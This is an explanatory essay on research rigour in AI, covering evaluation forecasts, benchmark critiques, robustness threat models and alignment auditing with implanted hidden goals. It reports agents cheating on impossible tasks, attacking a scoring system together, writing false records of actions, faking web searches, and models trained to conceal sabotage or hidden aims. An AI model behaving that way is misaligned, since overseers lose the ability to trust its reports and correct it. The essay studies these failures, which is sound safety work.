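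Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so one that keeps trying to pass is left with no other option. Faulty tasks usually just distort a score, but these also gave the agents a reason to attack the scoring. Testers sometimes include impossible tasks on purpose, because any pass reveals cheating. The incident is a strong argument for doing so only where the agents are known to be securely isolated.

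The usual margin of error assumes independent runs, but these agents were in contact with each other, and over 90% of the 533 that were active in the shared exchange during the attack quickly joined in. Counting them as hundreds of separate observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence about the model's tendencies. The incident also does not provide a failure rate for deployment, because the 700 attackers are a small share of all the agents that OpenAI started and an ordinary user is unlikely to recreate their situation. It does show that agents of this kind can cause serious harm outside a test while trying to score well on it.

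Wijk and colleagues found false records of some actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. This weakens the main evidence reviewers use to identify cheating. OpenAI supplied the data for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

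### Forecasts checked against deployment

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts a model's behaviour in use is to forecast how often it will misbehave, release it and measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues did this with several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad responses was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

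The comparison covered 20 categories across three releases, giving 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of prohibited content whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time. A traditional test, made of real prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. Prompts selected because an old model failed on them apparently predict poorly how often a new model will fail on everything else.

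The high correlation is partly due to some kinds of misbehaviour always being much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall. Among the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where a forecast is most useful, it was more accurate in 8 of 11.

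One forecast greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than changes in what users asked, and they consider much of this fixable. For coding agents, whose actions depend on files and network services, they used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough context about the original session, another model could not tell the imitations from real sessions.

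Using real conversations also removes many of the cues that reveal a test. The simulated conversations produced signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, far closer than traditional tests. But the same grader scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the two would still agree if it missed a type of misbehaviour in both.

Outsiders can attempt a rougher version with WildChat in place of OpenAI's private data. The average forecast was then off by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. Neither version is likely to detect a failure that occurs only once in 10 million conversations.

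## Is research by formula and benchmark more rigorous?

The faults of benchmarks do not show that researchers would do better without them. Essays contain mistakes too, and these may be harder to find. Comparing the two is difficult partly because "rigorous" covers several demands, and a piece of research can meet some while failing others:

| Demand | How research can fail it |
|---|---|
| The claim is precise | It says a model "hallucinates" less, but not whether that means fewer false statements, less nonsense or fewer additions to a source text |
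| Some observation could refute the claim | It calls a defence robust without saying against what |
| Other people can repeat the result | One algorithm beats another only in its inventor's own code |
| The measure fits the concept | A score for bias mostly reflects how well the model reasons |
| The conclusion is no wider than the evidence | A high score on textbook algebra becomes proof of expert mathematical reasoning |

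### More than correct method

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that AI researchers usually reduce rigour to correct method. On that view, a paper is rigorous if its proofs and statistics are right, its benchmarks are large, and it compares its system with enough rivals. Olteanu and colleagues would also examine the paper's background knowledge, the norms and values that shape the work, its concepts, how it reports its findings and what it infers from them.

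Some researchers, for instance, have tried to predict people's criminality or political views from photographs of their faces. Even with a huge dataset and flawless statistics, such work rests on the long-discredited idea that a face reveals character. Checking the method would not expose this mistake, because it is in the researchers' initial assumption.

Researchers who use a correct method must also choose how to report the result. Suppose recommendation system A is more accurate for the few people who rate thousands of films, while system B is more accurate for the many who rate ten. A has the lower error when it is averaged over all ratings, but B does when it is averaged for each person first and then over people. Both calculations are correct, and a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

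Olteanu and colleagues adopt from earlier work the standard that an interpretation should stand up to scrutiny by people who have the same evidence, even if they would not all have arrived at it independently. A case study or an essay can meet this standard even when a leaderboard does not.

The clearest advantage of benchmarks is that their results are easy to repeat, since code, data and models are easy to copy. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between getting similar numbers by rerunning an experiment and reaching the same broad conclusion after changing the set-up. He notes that conclusions about which algorithm is best often change with the experimental settings. This happened in DomainBed, where specialised algorithms lost most of their lead once every algorithm got the same treatment.

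### Mathematics that does not support the claim

Formulas can make a paper look more rigorous than it is. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls one version of this "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer. It means mixing formal and informal claims so that readers cannot tell which claims the mathematics supports. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what convinces reviewers, not endorsing the practice.

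One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. The paper includes a theorem that the method converges when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem had little bearing on the method's main use. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. This hardly affected the case for using Adam, which was based on its strong results in practice.

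A simple way to check whether a theorem supports a paper's main claim is to ask what would happen to the claim if the theorem were false. The guarantee from randomised smoothing would disappear if its proof failed, so the proof supports the claim. The claim for Adam survived the discovery of an error in its convergence proof. Adversarial training's use of Danskin's theorem is closer to Adam's case, because the evidence that the training works comes from experiments.

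Writing a vague idea as a symbol doesn't make it precise. Lipton and Steinhardt object to an equation in an earlier work that relates intelligence to "optimization power" and treats each as a single measurable number.

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise untested explanations in experimental papers. The inventors of batch normalisation, a common training technique, said that it works by reducing shifts in the distribution of a network's internal activations, but never said how to measure such a shift. Another paper then repeated this explanation as well known. Steinhardt admits that he once wrote that high-dimensional data give attackers more room, without doing an experiment to measure the effect. Readers can accept an untested argument in an empirical paper because of the experiments around it.

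As a remedy, they suggest labeling speculation. They praise the paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for keeping its lengthy comparison with sexual reproduction in a section marked as motivation.

### What a threat model makes refutable

The best argument for formal claims comes from research on attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that a scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict, and that without a threat model, claims about defences are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

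Suppose a company says its image classifier resists attack. A critic fools the classifier with an altered picture, and the company replies that it did not mean that kind of attack. If the company can always reply this way, no experiment counts against the claim. But if the claim covers every possible attacker, it is false, because an attacker could tamper with the network's parameters.

Now suppose the company says that the attacker knows everything about the network but may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Any picture that fools the network counts against the claim, provided it stays within that limit. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the limits a defence states. An attack that exceeds them may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

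The record of failed defences partly supports this argument. Their makers had stated precise claims, so other researchers could show that the defences failed. But the makers had often not tried hard enough to refute those claims themselves, which shows that a claim can be refutable without being well tested.

Researchers can also state much of a threat model in ordinary words rather than mathematics. The argument therefore supports stating conditions, which an essay can do too. For example, someone who predicts that AI systems will deceive their developers can say which systems will do so, under what circumstances, and what observation would show the prediction is wrong.

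Nor does an exact definition settle which definition to use. Carlini and colleagues give two common ones for robustness. One is the worst-case loss within a limit, and the other is the average size of the smallest change that fools the model. Take two models and three test pictures, with invented numbers:

| | Smallest change that fools the model | Average | Pictures safe at a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
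| Model A | 1, 1 and 10 | 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Model B | 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Model A is more robust than model B by the average but less robust at the limit. The formulas also allow the median in place of the average, and by the median B is again more robust, by 3 to 1. Choosing between these measures requires an argument about what attackers will do, which is not part of the formulas.

### The record of intuition

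Ren and colleagues, who measured which safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, argue that abstract verbal arguments with several steps are a poor guide to which safety problems larger models will solve, because deep learning often defies intuition. For example, the argument that smarter models will be harder to fool matched image classifiers' results on fixed sets of difficult pictures, but not their results on attacks that search for new difficult pictures.

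Each uncertain step in an argument also makes the whole argument less likely to be right. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 59%.

They accept that philosophical speculation can help people look ahead, and they credit early conceptual work with the idea of corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. They object more narrowly to using philosophical arguments to predict what training will produce or to set research priorities.

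The argument is strong against confident predictions of that kind, but a correlation only shows how a benchmark behaves, and Ren and colleagues concede that a benchmark may not measure the property it is named after. If a truthfulness test mainly measures knowledge of common misconceptions, larger models will do better on it. That result would not refute the claim that larger models will also be better at deceiving people, and deciding whether the test is relevant to that claim requires conceptual work.

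They propose a measured correlation only as a starting point, since truthfulness seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models. That seems right, and it is at least a definite prediction that can be tested on the next models.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar preference by asking how people tell good research from bad. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number go up" work, such as reducing a model's error in predicting text, researchers judge results by a metric. In normal science, such as biology, they also have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly think and argue, and never get to see the answer.

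Carlsmith attributes the success of the sciences largely to empirical feedback and formal methods. Fields with less of either seem to have more trouble. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited access to living brains, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Philosophers and political thinkers have made progress, but their disagreements are more widespread and last longer.

This matters to him because he wants AI systems to do much of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended). If people cannot recognise good work, they cannot reliably train an AI system to produce it. He is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, most of which he considers normal science rather than an attempt to raise one number.

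Conceptual research compares poorly partly by definition, since Carlsmith calls research conceptual only to the extent that nobody can test it before having to rely on it. Questions about deceptive AI systems became more empirical as models improved and researchers could experiment on them. The record on questions that remain conceptual will therefore always look worse than the record on those that people settled by argument and later confirmed.

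His comparison is also about how easy work is to judge, not how much it matters. He expects building safe superintelligence to require conceptual research, and he considers even a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) partly conceptual. Somebody has to combine the separate test results into one assessment of risk, and no single experiment can check that step.

### A score for alignment auditing

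A 2025 exchange about alignment auditing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, applied these positions to a particular metric. In alignment auditing, people or AI agents investigate a model for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies.

The proposal built on an experiment by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that audit other models. The researchers deliberately implanted a problem in each target model, so they knew the right answer:

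| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the hidden goal of a model trained to conceal it | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when a further procedure combined the findings of many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold many conversations to find any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours |

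The researchers combined runs because the investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the higher figure may come more from repeated attempts than from better investigation. The red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10 also required a person to review the many suspicious conversations it collected.

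Anthropic lists several weaknesses. The researchers used the hidden-goal model both to develop the investigator and to test it. Implanted problems may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. The agents also failed in ways a person would not, such as by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help human auditors.

Sam Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, was most interested in using the agents to measure how much a particular tool helps an audit. Researchers can run the same audit many times with and without the tool and compare the success rates. In the hidden-goal audit, interpretability tools and tools for searching the training data helped most. Marks proposed that auditing researchers should see their job as building tools that raise an agent's success rate on standard test cases.

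Marks thinks alignment researchers suffer from lacking such a measure. Newcomers do not know what to work on, a few prominent people decide what counts as progress, and a project gets little feedback until readers react to the finished paper. For example, a researcher who develops methods for comparing two models might say the goal is to reveal differences between them. Marks would have that researcher build a tool that helps an agent discover something specific, such as that a model trained on insecure code has become malicious more generally. The claim that the tool helps is precise enough that an experiment could show it to be false.

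Marks heavily qualified the proposal. The field had only one high-quality test case for open-ended audits, and outsiders had no open version of it. He said the measure had "the right shape" but still needed a lot of work.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed strongly in a comment on Marks's post, calling "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest advances replace the concepts a field uses to describe its problems, so a score based on the old concepts cannot compare the new theory with the old one. For example, predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Physicists after Galileo likewise would not have known which number to improve to reach later discoveries.

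Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He considers it healthy for junior researchers to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field. Machine learning researchers already improve numbers without explaining the resulting systems, and he sees this as an important reason alignment is such a serious problem.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending one particular metric, not calling for metrics in general. He argued that Ngo's reasoning, if correct, would count against proposing any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric, and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with this one. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought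 possible.

The bomb tested an insight after somebody had already had it. Ngo would accept that kind of test, since he wants theories to make powerful and novel predictions. But the bomb does not show that a score chosen beforehand would have led anyone to atomic physics. Ngo's examples have a weakness too, because they are all theories that succeeded. They leave out the many people who ignored scores and followed their own judgement to theories that failed.

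Robustness research supports part of each position. Schwinn and colleagues blame its slow progress largely on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers, as Ngo might have expected, but their remedy is more measurable objectives. Marks's score meets the demands for precise, refutable and repeatable claims about a tool. It cannot show whether success on the test cases is the right goal, which is what Ngo's objection is about.

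Researchers have since begun to use AI systems to raise such scores. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude worked autonomously to train models to do better on several public alignment benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". The choice of score matters more when research is automated, because an automated researcher may keep trying to raise a score where a human could notice that it no longer makes sense and stop.

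### Whether the test cases resemble the danger

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found Marks's proposal reasonable but worried that the test cases would differ from the misalignment that concerns him most. Current models are generally bad at concealing secret aims, so auditors can often uncover those aims just by talking to the models in the right way. Greenblatt does not expect this to work on the AI systems he fears, so tools that do well on today's test cases could be of little use on those systems.

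He considered the objection that very powerful systems may also be bad at concealment. He answered that such systems would be much easier to audit, so there is less to gain from preparing for them.

Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, thought that building good test cases was the hardest and most important part. He thought the auditing agents mattered much less, because researchers already had a fairly good idea of which tools worked from trying them. He also expected most methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given test case, which makes an average misleading. Suppose one tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60% on each of ten cases, while another raises it from 0% to 100% on one case and does nothing for the others. Both add 10 points to the average, but Roger would value the second tool much more, because it lets auditors find something they could not find before.

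Marks agreed that the test cases were important. He estimated that the hidden-goal model had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months. But he still wanted agents, because they make an audit repeatable. People can't investigate the same model again once they have learned the answer, whereas a new copy of an agent starts without that knowledge.

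Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, published a larger set of test cases, *AuditBench*, in March 2026. They implanted each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or arguing subtly against regulating AI, in four models by different training methods, which gave 56 models. They then trained the models not to admit their behaviour when asked. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, with 16 audits per model for each set. In each audit, an agent could list up to ten suspected behaviours, and a language model judged whether any of them was correct.

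The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which had a second model write varied prompts for the target and gave the agent all the responses, raised this above 50%. Interpretability tools were less effective overall and helped mainly on the easier targets.

This result differs from the one in 2025, when interpretability tools were among the most useful. Marks thought then that the finding might be the strongest experimental evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. The later study used different models, tools and agents, so it is not a failed replication of the earlier experiment. But the ranking of tools from one test case did not hold across a broader set, which is the kind of change in conclusions that Nguyen warns about.

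The results also support Roger. On one group of models, an interpretability tool raised the success rate for the behaviour about AI regulation from 0% to 88%, which the modest overall average would hide. If success depends this heavily on the behaviour, the study also provides less information than 896 independent audits per set of tools would. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points if the audits were independent, but about ±26 if all the audits of a behaviour succeeded or failed together. The real margin is somewhere between the two, and comparing tools on the same behaviours reduces the uncertainty.

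In the most resistant groups, training reduced the models' confession rate to between 1% and 2%, so they do conceal something. But Greenblatt's worry remains, because a model that has learned to deny a habit is still much easier to investigate than one that understands the audit and plans around it. Anthropic later tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit in a blind game with three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the first three to hide their sabotage, so even a perfect result would show only that the audit catches the easier cases.

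### Standards for work without a score

Conceptual work can meet several of the demands without measuring anything. Nguyen's example is the disagreement over whether AI systems are intelligent. One group of researchers called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, said that current systems were not even as smart as a cat. Nguyen points out that the GPT-4 researchers emphasised performance and LeCun emphasised reasoning and planning. The two claims no longer contradict each other once they are separated in this way, and people can look for evidence about each. Such work can make disagreements more precise, though Nguyen does not expect it to end them.

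Anyone making an argument about what AI systems will do should use clear terms, state the assumptions, say what would count against them, and look for cases in which the conclusion fails. Greenblatt's objection meets this standard fairly well. It rests on an assumption that researchers can check, that today's models conceal things badly, and he addressed the case in which powerful systems also conceal things badly.

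Nguyen notes that in interpretability research, several plausible explanations can often account for the same network behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the behaviour. A rigorous explanation should therefore predict something that competing explanations do not, and researchers should test that prediction by other means.

In one of the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, the agent used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. The most active features across 50 general prompts included groups related to AI governance and regulation. The agent took this as a sign that the model had unusual views on AI regulation, wrote new prompts to test the idea, and confirmed it. The default agent had never found this behaviour in models trained the same way.

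The feature list alone would have been weak evidence, since an ordinary model may have similar features. The follow-up prompts could have shown that the explanation was wrong, and the researchers could check the answer because they had implanted the behaviour. They also found that tools which revealed a hidden behaviour in a separate test often failed to help the agent, because the agent used them too little or could not tell useful signs from noise. Showing that a tool extracts the right information is therefore not enough to show that it improves an audit.

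With a real model, nobody knows in advance which faults an audit should find. Marks suggested testing auditors on released models whose faults were discovered in use, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. This would show whether an audit could have found those faults before release, but not how many others remain undiscovered.
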